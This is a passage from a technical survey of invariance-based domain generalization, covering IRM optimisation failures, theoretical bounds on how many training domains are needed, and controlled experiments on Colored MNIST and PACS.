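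Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. In a linear example with two spurious features, removing one raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. On CelebA, a model given both hair colour and the earrings attribute had 68.5% accuracy when the earrings attribute was set to its most damaging value for each picture. A model given the earrings attribute without hair colour had 66.7% accuracy in the same test.

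### Costs from optimisation

A network may also lose more accuracy than its constraint requires, because training fails to find the best predictor that satisfies it. Zhao and colleagues provide a test for this in binary classification. If the input determines label and domain, and the features satisfy

$$\frac{I(A;Z)}{I(A;Y)} + \frac{H(Y \mid Z)}{\Delta \cdot H(A)} > 1,$$

then other features exist that preserve more information about the label and reveal no more about the domain. In the cow example $I(A;Y)$ is 0.12 bits and $\Delta \cdot H(A)$ is 0.4 bits. Features that reveal 0.06 bits about the country and leave 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the animal give a sum of about 1.25, so part of their loss is avoidable. The quantities have to be estimated from samples, which is harder for the high-dimensional features of a large network.

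Chen and colleagues examine why such losses arise in IRM and find two separate problems. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the original constraint with a weaker one that admits additional predictors. In their two-feature example, where $X_1$ agrees with the label 90% of the time in both domains, the original constraint selects the rule based on $X_1$ alone. The weaker constraint also accepts a rule that uses $X_2$ and has a lower training loss, so IRMv1 selects that rule instead. Changing the weight on the invariance penalty does not help, because the penalty is equally low for both rules. The resulting model gives up less training performance than true invariance would require, but it is not invariant.

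The other problem is that the two parts of the objective conflict. Their gradients point in different directions, and reducing the penalty often increases the training loss. Chen and colleagues describe the best available compromises as a Pareto front, the set of models for which neither the penalty nor the training loss can be reduced without increasing the other. Minimising a sum of the two with a fixed weight $\lambda$ can reach only the parts of the front that curve outwards, so no value of $\lambda$ works if the desired model lies on another part. Even where a suitable value exists, a slightly smaller one may leave the network using the spurious feature, and a slightly larger one may stop it from learning useful features.

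Chen and colleagues address each problem separately. They add the V-REx penalty to IRMv1 and prove that, in the family of two-feature examples above, the combination recovers exactly the predictors that the original IRM constraint allows. Instead of keeping the weights fixed, they use an optimiser that adjusts them during training, and they choose among finished models by the same criterion. They report that the optimiser made IRMv1 competitive on six WILDS datasets, and that the selection rule improved the chosen models by up to 10% across three datasets from the benchmark of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. These gains, measured on unseen domains, suggest that poor optimisation had held the constrained models back, but they do not show how much of the lost ID accuracy better optimisation would restore.

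## Theory: how many training distributions the guarantees need

An invariance constraint can rule out only patterns that differ between the training domains, so with a single domain the IRM constraint rules out nothing. Suppose ERM finds the featuriser $\phi$ and classifier $w$ with the lowest possible risk in that domain. Then $w$ must be the best classifier on $\phi$, because a better one would lower the risk further. This is all the constraint requires, so IRM returns the same model as ERM. The other methods also lose their effect, because the variance of a single risk is zero, the worst-domain risk is the risk in the only domain, and CORAL and domain-adversarial training have no second domain to compare with the first.

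Splitting one dataset into two random halves does not help because, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, both halves follow the same distribution. A spurious feature such as landscape therefore has the same relation to the label in each. In a finite sample, the halves differ slightly by chance, so the constraint acts on noise.

Splitting the data by a recorded variable produces different domains, but it can destroy the invariance. In the linear example where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ is stable before the split. Suppose the cases with positive $Y$ go in one domain and those with negative $Y$ in another. With a noise variance of 10, the best prediction of $Y$ at $X_1 = 0$ is then 2.5 in the first domain and $-2.5$ in the second. Methods that infer domains from pooled data therefore need further assumptions.

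### What a second domain adds

For linear rules and squared error, the IRM constraint becomes one equation per domain. A rule with weights $v$ satisfies it in domain $e$ if scaling all its predictions up or down would not reduce the error there:

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(v^\top X - Y)\, v^\top X\big] = 0.$$

The solutions of each equation form an ellipsoid, and an invariant rule must lie on the ellipsoids of all the training domains. In the linear example, a domain with noise variance $\sigma^2$ gives

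$$\sigma^2\big(v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2\big) + v_2^2 = 0.$$

With one domain, infinitely many rules solve this equation, including the ERM rule, the rule that uses $X_1$ alone and the best rule that uses $X_2$ alone. With two different values of $\sigma^2$, both equations can hold only if the bracket and $v_2^2$ are each zero. That leaves the trivial rule ($v_1 = 0$, $v_2 = 0$) and the causal rule ($v_1 = 1$, $v_2 = 0$). IRM also minimises the training error, so it selects the causal rule.

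### Linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear problems with more features. The label is a linear function of hidden invariant features $Z_1$, plus noise $\epsilon$ that is independent of them. The learner observes a $d$-dimensional input $X$, which is a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and spurious features $Z_2$. The spurious features may correlate with $Z_1$ and with the noise in any way. The representation is a matrix $\Phi$ of rank $r$, meaning that it preserves $r$ independent directions of the input.

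The theorem states that a predictor that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains of this kind, provided that the training domains lie in "linear general position". This condition has two parts. The number of domains must exceed

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r},$$

and for every non-zero vector $x$ the vectors $\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]x - \mathbb{E}_e[X\epsilon]$, one for each domain, must span more than $d - r$ dimensions. The second part excludes redundant domains. Two random halves of a dataset, for example, contribute the same vector twice. Arjovsky and colleagues show that covariance matrices violating it form a set of measure zero, so domains whose covariances vary freely would almost certainly satisfy it. Real domains may vary in far fewer ways.

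For an input with 100 dimensions, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Rank $r$ | $d - r + d/r$ | Smallest sufficient number of domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 50 | 52 | 53 |
| 90 | 11.1 | 12 |

A representation of higher rank needs fewer domains. Arjovsky and colleagues call this encouraging because such a representation also destroys less information. However, discarding all the spurious dimensions limits the rank. If 50 of the 100 dimensions are spurious, the rank is at most 50.

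They also describe the theorem as pessimistic and report that two domains are often enough. In the two-feature example above, for instance, $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, so the formula requires four domains, but two suffice. Their synthetic experiment extended that example to 10 causal and 10 non-causal features, for which the formula gives 13 domains at $r = 10$. They used three, one of them to choose $\lambda$. In all eight versions of the experiment, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM, usually by orders of magnitude. Their Colored MNIST experiment used two training domains.

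### More domains than spurious dimensions

The theorem does not cover what happens with too few domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) address this case for classification in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They also object that the earlier theorem does not link the rank of the representation to the IRM objective, so it does not guarantee that minimising the objective produces a good predictor.

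In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and two groups of hidden features depend on it:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every domain, while those of the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ change from one domain to the next. The learner sees a function $x = f(z_c, z_e)$ and has unlimited data from each of $E$ training domains. If $f$ is linear, the predictor that makes the best use of the invariant features alone is the optimum of the IRM objective if and only if

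$$E > d_e.$$

The upper half of this result needs mild conditions that exclude degenerate cases, and the lower half needs the spurious means $\mu_e$ to be linearly independent.

A small example shows why two domains can be too few. Suppose there is one invariant feature with mean $y$ and two spurious features, all with variance 1. The spurious features have means $2y$ and $y$ in the first domain and $y$ and $2y$ in the second. Each spurious feature's relation to the label changes between domains, but their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both. The sum therefore satisfies the constraint, and IRM can use it.

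| Features used | Accuracy in both training domains | Accuracy if the spurious means reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 6.8% |

IRM selects the last rule because it has the lowest training risk. ERM selects it too, since the two spurious features are symmetric in the pooled data, so the constraint changes neither training accuracy nor OOD performance. Adding a third training domain, in which both spurious features have mean $y$, forces IRM to use the invariant feature. The sum of the spurious features now has mean $2y$ in the third domain and $3y$ in the other two, and no other weighting of them works in all three. IRM's accuracy in the first two domains then falls to 84.1%.

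In general, a misleading combination of spurious features is a direction $p$ that satisfies

$$p^\top \mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training domain } e,$$

with the same constant $c$ throughout. The best weight on such a feature is the same in every domain. This is a system of $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, so it has a solution whenever the means are independent and $E \le d_e$.

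Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. With balanced classes, this happens in every domain where $c\,\sigma_e > \lVert \mu_c \rVert / \sigma_c$ (for $p$ of unit length), that is, where the misleading combination separates the classes better than the invariant features do. In their numerical examples, the condition held until the number of domains reached roughly $d_e - d_c$.

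The threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, $E > d_e$, can be far lower than the earlier bound of Arjovsky and colleagues. For 784-pixel images that depend linearly on 10 invariant and 20 spurious features, the earlier bound at rank 10 requires 853 domains, while the threshold requires 21. Even 21 may be hard to reach, and Rosenfeld and colleagues describe $E > d_e$ as perhaps unlikely.

The threshold also depends on how the domains differ. If the spurious features have the same means in every domain and only their noise variance changes, the equations require $p^\top\mu = c\,\sigma_1^2 = c\,\sigma_2^2$, which is possible only for $c = 0$. Two domains are then enough to rule out every misleading combination, however many spurious features there are. A similar effect may explain why so few domains sufficed in Arjovsky and colleagues' synthetic experiment, where the domains differed in the levels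 of several noise terms.

### Non-linear features

When $f$ is not linear, counting equations no longer works. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a featuriser that behaves differently in different regions. Close to the training domains it returns only the invariant features, and everywhere else it returns all of them. If every spurious feature has variance 1, the share of training examples in the second region is at most

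$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the first region. With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about 4 examples in a million. On the rest of the training data the predictor is identical to the best invariant predictor, so its penalty is negligible. Its training risk can be slightly lower, because on the remaining examples it uses the spurious features as well.

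In a sufficiently different domain, almost all examples fall in the second region. With 10 training domains, the predictor agrees with ERM on at least 99.95% of examples from a new domain if that domain's spurious mean lies at least 44 units from every training mean and its mirror image. A typical example lies about 10 units from the mean of its own domain. If the spurious features are also strongly reversed in the new domain, and the weights ERM gives them work reasonably well in each training domain, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97%.

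The construction assumes very little about the data. The function $f$ may be any function that maps different sets of features to different inputs, and the proof extends to other distributions concentrated around their means. But the construction requires a featuriser flexible enough to switch between the two behaviours, and the proof shows only that such a solution exists, not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the example relies on domains that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorise them.

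Under these assumptions, no fixed number of domains guarantees success. The training domains have to approximately cover the range of possible domains, and Rosenfeld and colleagues observe that ERM or Group DRO should then do as well as IRM. Covering that range may be infeasible when there are many spurious features. Comparing volumes shows that covering a ball in $d_e$ dimensions with balls of half its radius takes at least $2^{d_e}$ of them, or about a million for 20 dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive corresponding results for V-REx and several other alternatives to IRM.

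### When two domains identify the invariance

Kamath and colleagues find a much smaller requirement in a simplified Colored MNIST with two binary features. The digit feature, $X_1$, disagrees with the label with the same probability in every domain, while for the colour feature, $X_2$, this probability, $\beta_e$, varies between domains. They prove that any two domains with different values of $\beta_e$ identify all the predictors that are invariant over the whole family of domains. The result agrees with the threshold $E > d_e$ because the spurious feature has one dimension, although the data model is different.

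Even with two domains, the practical method, IRMv1, can fail because its weaker constraint still allows predictors that are not invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which $X_1$ is wrong 10% of the time, while $X_2$ is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. The table gives half the mean squared error, which is 0.5 for a model that always predicts zero.

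| Method | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, weaker constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors choose the label that $X_1$ indicates, so each has 90% accuracy in every domain. They differ in confidence, and the weaker constraint makes the model rely on $X_2$ even more than ERM does. Adding any number of training domains in which $X_2$ is wrong less than 28% of the time leaves the result unchanged. A larger $\lambda$ doesn't help either, because it moves the solution from the ERM row towards the last row. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a Colored MNIST version of this example, IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses, although IRMv1 did clearly better on the original Colored MNIST.

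The original IRM objective can also select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In another example, two features each give an invariant predictor, with losses of 0.47 and $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ varies between domains from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta_e$ is negative in every training domain, IRM selects the second predictor, whose loss approaches 0.5 in the worst new domain, no better than always predicting zero. Again, adding more training domains with negative $\theta_e$ would not correct the choice.

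Kamath and colleagues then ask when invariance across the training domains extends to unseen ones. In their setup, a numerical parameter determines each domain's distribution. If the distribution merely changes continuously with the parameter, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the distribution can change differently outside the range they cover. If it changes analytically, as polynomials and exponentials do, its behaviour in one region determines its behaviour everywhere. For finite sets of inputs and labels, almost any two training domains are then enough to identify the predictors that satisfy the original constraint in all domains. The proof for the weaker constraint requires training domains that fill a region of parameter values.

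### Samples per domain

Almost all of these results assume unlimited data from each domain. With finite samples, the estimated relation between an invariant feature and the label differs slightly between domains, so probably no useful predictor satisfies the constraint exactly. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three domains in which $X_1$ is wrong 25% of the time. The weaker form of IRM learned the correct predictor from the exact distributions. When they changed the error rates of both features by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might, it predicted zero for every input. The method therefore has to tolerate small violations of the constraint.

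*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much data such a tolerant version needs when it allows a penalty of up to $\epsilon$. The paper distinguishes two kinds of shift. In the first, covariate shift, the domains contain different mixes of inputs, but the full input has the same relation to the label in every domain. ERM and IRM then converge on the same correct predictor and need similar amounts of data, so the constraint brings no clear advantage.

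In the second kind, some features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. ERM remains biased in this case even with unlimited data. For linear models, IRM comes within a distance of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the desired predictor once the total number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},$$

where $L'$ bounds the slope of the loss, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Halving the distance requires $\epsilon$ to fall to a quarter, and the number of examples in the guarantee then rises sixteenfold.

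This formula applies only if there are enough domains. The linear result assumes general position with $r = 1$, the most demanding case of the condition above. If the label depends on the invariant features through a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of domains must be on the order of $n^p$, where $n$ is the input dimension. Ignoring constants, $n = 20$ requires 20 domains for a linear model, 400 for a quadratic one and 8,000 for a cubic one.

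Ahuja and colleagues tested how sample size affects IRM and ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST, each with two training domains and between 1,000 and 60,000 examples. On the version with covariate shift, the two methods performed similarly. On the other three, ERM did poorly on the test domain at every sample size, while IRM did better. However, when a hidden cause linked colour and label, IRM's error was still 45%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

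### A logarithmic number of domains

Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear threshold is specific to IRM, and another algorithm may need fewer domains. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) show this in *Iterative Feature Matching* for a variant of the same Gaussian model. In this variant, the covariance matrix of the $d_s$ spurious features contains a random component that differs between domains, so the domains differ in many more ways than in the original model.

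Their algorithm divides the training domains into groups and uses a new group in each round. It looks for the largest set of feature directions whose covariances, given the label, match across the domains in that group. The invariant features always match. A combination of spurious features may match by chance in one group, but it is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round removes about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so 1,024 of them take about 10 rounds. The algorithm trains a classifier after the last round. The total number of domains needed grows as $\log d_s$, apart from further logarithmic factors in the number needed per round.

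The extra variation is not enough for the other methods. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM can still select purely spurious features when $E \le d_s$. For ERM, they construct cases in which good training accuracy implies failure. For example, if the invariant features have a mean of length 0.1 and all noise has a standard deviation of at least 1, any linear classifier with at least 57.9% accuracy in every training domain errs on at least half of the examples when the spurious means reverse.

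In a simulation with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features, they used between 3 and 15 training domains, fewer than the 33 that IRM's threshold would require. Their algorithm had the highest test accuracy for a given number of domains, and it and CORAL both needed far fewer domains than ERM or IRM.

The guarantee requires the invariant features to have the same distribution within each class in every domain. The linear example of Arjovsky and colleagues violates this assumption, so the algorithm, like other conditional matching methods, would keep the spurious feature in that example no matter how many domains it was trained on. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of domains under their model, but they consider it too brittle to use outside that model.

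### Domains as a sample from a population

The guarantees so far concern the worst domain that could arise. In another line of theory, domains are random draws from a population, such as all the hospitals in a country, and the goal is low average error on the next draw. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues trace this approach to work by Blanchard, Lee and Scott in 2011, whose error bounds depend on properties of the population. More domains then help in much the same way as more examples do in ordinary learning.

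Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound for this setting that applies to every learning algorithm. They measure excess error, the amount by which the learned classifier's average error over the population exceeds that of the best possible classifier. For the hardest population of domains, it is at least

$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{E\,h},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right),$$

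where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is the number of distinct inputs in their construction. The parameter $h$, between 0 and 1, is small when the population is close to evenly divided over the right label. If the first term is the smaller one, halving the excess error takes twice as many domains. If the second is smaller, it takes four times as many.

The bound holds even with unlimited data from every training domain, because those data give no direct information about domains outside the sample. It does not give the number of domains needed for any particular dataset, since it leaves $c$ unspecified and describes the hardest population.

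Wang and colleagues nevertheless blame a lack of training domains for the failure of existing methods on Colored MNIST in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark. The theorem does not establish this. Kamath and colleagues prove that two domains are enough to identify the invariant predictor in the idealised version of that dataset, so the methods may instead fail because of the practical objective, the optimisation or the model selection.

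Their experiments do show a strong effect of the number of domains. They generated versions of Colored MNIST, drawing the probability that colour and label disagree uniformly between 0 and 1 for each training domain. In the test domain this probability is 0.5, so colour does not predict the label there and a perfect digit classifier would reach 75%.

| Training domains | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
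|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 67.1% | 65.9% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few additional domains, and ERM benefits without any constraint. This is because of how the domains are sampled. With four domains, the average rate at which colour and label disagree is typically about 0.14 away from 0.5, so colour still predicts the label in the pooled data. With 192 domains it is typically only 0.02 away, so ERM gains little from using colour. These results support collecting many varied domains, but they are not evidence that a constraint is needed to benefit from them. If colour disagreed with the label 10% to 20% of the time in every training domain, adding more such domains would not remove the spurious link from the pooled data.

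*Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a similar curve for domains that vary in a structured way. On 2-Moons, an artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped classes, its method's test error was below 10% with 20 training domains and below 5% with more than 50. This result is for one method on a toy dataset and does not establish a general minimum number of domains.

### The requirements compared

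The number of domains required depends mainly on what a theorem assumes about how they differ. Two are enough if a single known kind of variation exposes every spurious feature, but no fixed number is enough if the spurious features can vary freely and the model can memorise the training domains. Practitioners seldom know the number of spurious dimensions, so the formulas are hard to apply to real datasets even when their other assumptions are plausible.

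| Result | Main assumptions | Number of training domains |
|---|---|---|
| One-domain argument | Any data; IRM constraint | One has no effect |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | Linear data; representation of rank $r$; general position | More than $d - r + d/r$ is sufficient |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, linear | Gaussian features; independent spurious means; IRM | More than $d_e$ is necessary and sufficient |
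| Rosenfeld and colleagues, non-linear | Gaussian features; very flexible featuriser; penalised IRM | No fixed number; domains must roughly cover the possible ones |
| Kamath and colleagues | Finite inputs and labels; analytic variation; original IRM constraint | Almost any two identify the invariant predictors |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial model of degree $p$; finite samples; tolerant IRM | Order of $n^p$ in the guarantee |
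| Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues | Gaussian features; randomly varying covariances; iterative matching | Order of $\log d_s$ is sufficient, up to further logarithmic factors |
| Wang and colleagues | Hardest population of domains; any algorithm; excess error $\epsilon$ | At least order of $1/\epsilon$ or $1/\epsilon^2$, depending on $h$ |

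## Controlled experiments: the size of the cost when the spurious feature is known

In most datasets, nobody knows how much of a model's accuracy comes from spurious features, so a loss of accuracy under a constraint is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore build datasets with a spurious feature of known strength. They can then calculate the best possible accuracy with and without that feature, and any further loss must come from the training method or limited data.

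### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from the MNIST handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. The model has to predict the resulting label. To choose each image's colour, they copied this label and flipped the copy with probability 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain. They then coloured the image red if the copy was 1 and green if it was 0.

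Because of the label noise, a model that reads every digit correctly agrees with 75% of the labels in any domain. The most accurate rule for the pooled training data predicts the label from the colour and reaches 85% accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on these data and averaged the results over ten runs. They gave one network only greyscale images, so it could not use colour. The last two rows of the table give the accuracies of ideal rules.

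| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal colour rule | 85% | 10% |
| Ideal digit rule | 75% | 75% |

The training accuracies of ERM and IRM differ by 16.6 points, a gap that can be divided into four parts using the other rows. This breakdown is calculated from the published accuracies, and Arjovsky and colleagues do not report it themselves.

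| Source of the difference | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| ERM's memorisation of training examples | 87.4 − 85 | 2.4 |
| Information in the colour | 85 − 75 | 10.0 |
| Greyscale network's shortfall from the ideal digit rule | 75 − 73.5 | 1.5 |
| IRM's shortfall from the greyscale network | 73.5 − 70.8 | 2.7 |

Invariance requires giving up only the 10 points of accuracy that come from using colour. The greyscale network ignores colour and is more accurate than IRM in the training and test domains, so the last 2.7 points that IRM loses are due to its training method.

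IRM had not fully stopped using colour either. Suppose a model predicts from the digit but follows the colour in a share $u$ of the cases where the two conflict. Its accuracy then rises by $10u$ points in the training domains and falls by $65u$ points in the test domain. IRM's gap of 3.9 points between training and test accuracy corresponds to a $u$ of about 5%. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output, a curve that would be the same in every domain for an invariant model. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but differed at extreme outputs, possibly because few examples lie there.

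The published results do not include ERM's accuracy on fresh examples from the training domains, but the same reasoning gives a rough estimate. ERM's 17.1% in the test domain implies that it followed the colour in about 89% of conflicts, which would give it an ID accuracy of about 84%. If IRM's 70.8% also holds on fresh examples, its accuracy there is about 13 points lower than ERM's.

### When the exchange pays

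Whether a 10-point loss is worthwhile depends on how often the model will meet inputs like those in the test domain. Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs after deployment comes from the reversed domain and the rest from the training domains. The ideal colour rule then has an average accuracy of $85 - 75q$ per cent, while the ideal digit rule stays at 75%. They are equal at

$$q = \frac{10}{75} \approx 13\%.$$

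Above this share, the invariant rule is more accurate on average. The trained models need a larger share because they fall short of the ideal rules. If ERM's ID accuracy is 84%, as estimated, the greyscale network breaks even with ERM at a share of about 16%, and IRM does so at about 21%.

The break-even share also depends on how much the colour's relation to the label changes. If colour agreed with the label half the time in the new domain, the ideal digit rule would break even when 29% of inputs came from that domain. If colour still agreed at least 75% of the time, the digit rule would never be more accurate. These calculations use average accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues instead judge a rule by its risk in the worst domain that could arise. By that criterion, the digit rule is preferable if any domain with less than 75% agreement is possible, however rare.

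### How the design sets the cost

The cost is 10 points because the label noise was set to 25%. The table shows what it would be at other noise levels if colour still disagreed with the label in 15% of pooled training examples and 90% of test examples.

| Label noise | Best accuracy with colour | Best accuracy from the digit alone | Accuracy cost | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | Not applicable |
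| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0 | Not applicable |
| 20% | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 7% |
| 25% | 85% | 75% | 10 points | 13% |
| 30% | 85% | 70% | 15 points | 20% |

With less than 15% noise, the most accurate rule follows the digit anyway, so requiring invariance does not reduce accuracy. A network may still learn to use colour. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that spurious patterns are often simpler to detect than real ones, and that training on limited data favours simple solutions.

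Waterbirds corresponds to the first row because the bird alone determines the label. Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on this dataset with almost no loss of average accuracy. The contrast with Colored MNIST comes largely from the labels the designers chose, so we can't use either dataset to estimate the cost on natural data.

Colored MNIST is also a weak test of which constraint to use. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the features within each class could in principle solve the task as well as IRM, because the digit shapes and label frequencies are the same in every domain. They expect matching to fail if the mix of digits differs between domains, as it easily could in data from different sources.

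### Varying the strength of the constraint

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* tests six invariance weights on PACS, whereas a single comparison with ERM measures the loss in training-distribution accuracy at only one. The paper's penalty matches the features within each class across three training domains. A separate classifier, the probe, predicts the domain from the features.

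| $\lambda$ | Mismatch of features between domains | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

At $\lambda = 10$ the model is only slightly more accurate than guessing among the seven classes, which would give 14%. The near-zero mismatch suggests that the network mapped all images to nearly the same point. The penalty had become too strong relative to the classification loss. Invariance probably does not require this collapse, since people can recognise the objects in all four styles.

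The gain at $\lambda = 0.01$ is less certain than the collapse. The mismatch is almost the same as at 0.001, so closer matching does not obviously explain the 2.5-point improvement. All the reported accuracies also fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 409 images. If the test set was that small, the model classified only ten more images correctly at the peak than at $\lambda = 0$. In a comparison across all four PACS splits, matching every pair of training domains lowered the same architecture's OOD accuracy from 89.1% to 87.1%. A small weight may therefore have helped on this split without helping in general.

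The sweep did not record ID accuracy, so how much it fell at each weight, if at all, is unknown. Even the collapse at $\lambda = 10$ could in principle be limited to the unseen domain, although features that hardly vary would be of little use in the training domains too.

### Separating ID error from the shift gap

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, did record the error on held-out examples from the training domains as they varied the strength of each constraint. They also developed a way to locate the source of the remaining errors. For a trained network, they measure:

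1. the error on held-out examples from the training domains;
2. the error on unseen domains after refitting the final linear layer to labelled data from those domains;
3. the error on unseen domains after refitting that layer to data from the training and unseen domains together;
4. the error on unseen domains with the original final layer.

The first is the ID error and the last is the OOD error, so the steps between them divide up the shift gap. Suppose the four errors are 5%, 8%, 15% and 40%. The shift gap is then 35 points, of which 3 arise because the features separate the classes less well in the unseen domains, and 7 because no single final layer suits all domains. The other 25 arise because training did not find the final layer that would have worked best overall. The refitting uses labels from the unseen domains, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a training method.

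If adding the constraint lowers accuracy on the training distribution, the first error increases. Galstyan and colleagues call a large first error "underfitting", and expect it when the penalty is so strong that the network fails to learn useful features.

They tested seven algorithms, including ERM, on another coloured version of MNIST with five domains, each of which assigns its own random colour to each of three digits. Each colour is a list of 50 numbers, so an image has 50 channels instead of the usual three. Within a domain, the colour identifies the digit perfectly, but a new domain uses new colours. The digit's shape also determines the label, so an ideal model could ignore colour without losing accuracy.

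For most algorithms, the in-distribution error was close to zero, while the error on the unseen domain was usually above 80%. Their features did not distinguish the training domains from one another, but did distinguish the unseen domain from the training domains. Galstyan and colleagues prove that a model with no training error also has no error on unseen domains if its features match within each class across all training and unseen domains. A learner can check this condition only across the training domains, and the results on this dataset illustrate that difficulty.

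One method succeeded by adding to ERM a penalty on the statistical dependence between the features and the domain, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. With a penalty weight close to 1, the features matched across all domains, and the error was 9% in both the training and the unseen domains. The penalty therefore raised ID error by up to 9 percentage points and lowered OOD error by more than 70. Stronger penalties increased ID error further as the features collapsed.

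At a weight of 0.1 the penalty was too weak, and the error on the unseen domain stayed above 70% throughout training, though its sources changed. At first the error arose because the network had not learned the training domains. As the in-distribution error fell, the error on the unseen domain came increasingly from the features and the final layer. Testing at a single stopping point would not reveal this change.

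With a weight of 1, larger networks fitted the training domains better, but their features differed more between the training and unseen domains. A weight that works for a small network may therefore be too low for a large one.

### More domains under the same penalty

Adding training domains makes it harder for a spurious feature to satisfy the constraint, but it can also further reduce accuracy on the training distribution. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* proves that if features must match exactly across domains within each class, the best features for a larger set of domains retain no more information about the label than the best features for a subset. This is because any features that match across the larger set also match across the subset, so adding a domain never makes new features available.

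To test this, the researchers combined Colored MNIST with rotation. Each domain has its own rotation angle and its own rate at which colour and label disagree. In the test domain the digits are upright and colour is unrelated to the label, so the best achievable accuracy is again 75%. The researchers kept the total number of training images fixed while increasing the number of domains from 3 to 17. The table gives test accuracy for CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features, at three penalty weights.

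| Training domains | Weight 1 | Weight 100 | Weight 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 7 | 68.5% | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| 9 | 72.0% | 70.1% | 64.9% |
| 11 | 70.4% | 69.1% | 67.7% |
| 13 | 71.0% | 68.6% | 66.2% |
| 15 | 70.2% | 66.4% | 62.8% |
| 17 | 69.4% | 66.5% | 59.8% |

With three or five domains, CORAL performed no better than a model that relied entirely on colour, whatever the weight. Accuracy rose sharply with more domains and peaked at 9 or 11. Beyond the peak, it fell by 2.6 points at weight 1 and 7.9 points at weight 500, which is consistent with the explanation that matching many different domains removes useful information.

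The fixed budget complicates this reading, because going from 9 to 17 domains cuts the images per domain by almost half, which makes estimates of the means and covariances less reliable. The comparison also lacks an ERM baseline, which would show how much of the decline occurs without a penalty. The paper's own method, which matches only selected groups of domains, declined by 1.9 points from a peak of 75.3%. As in the PACS sweep, the results cover only the unseen domain.

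### Training domains that resemble each other

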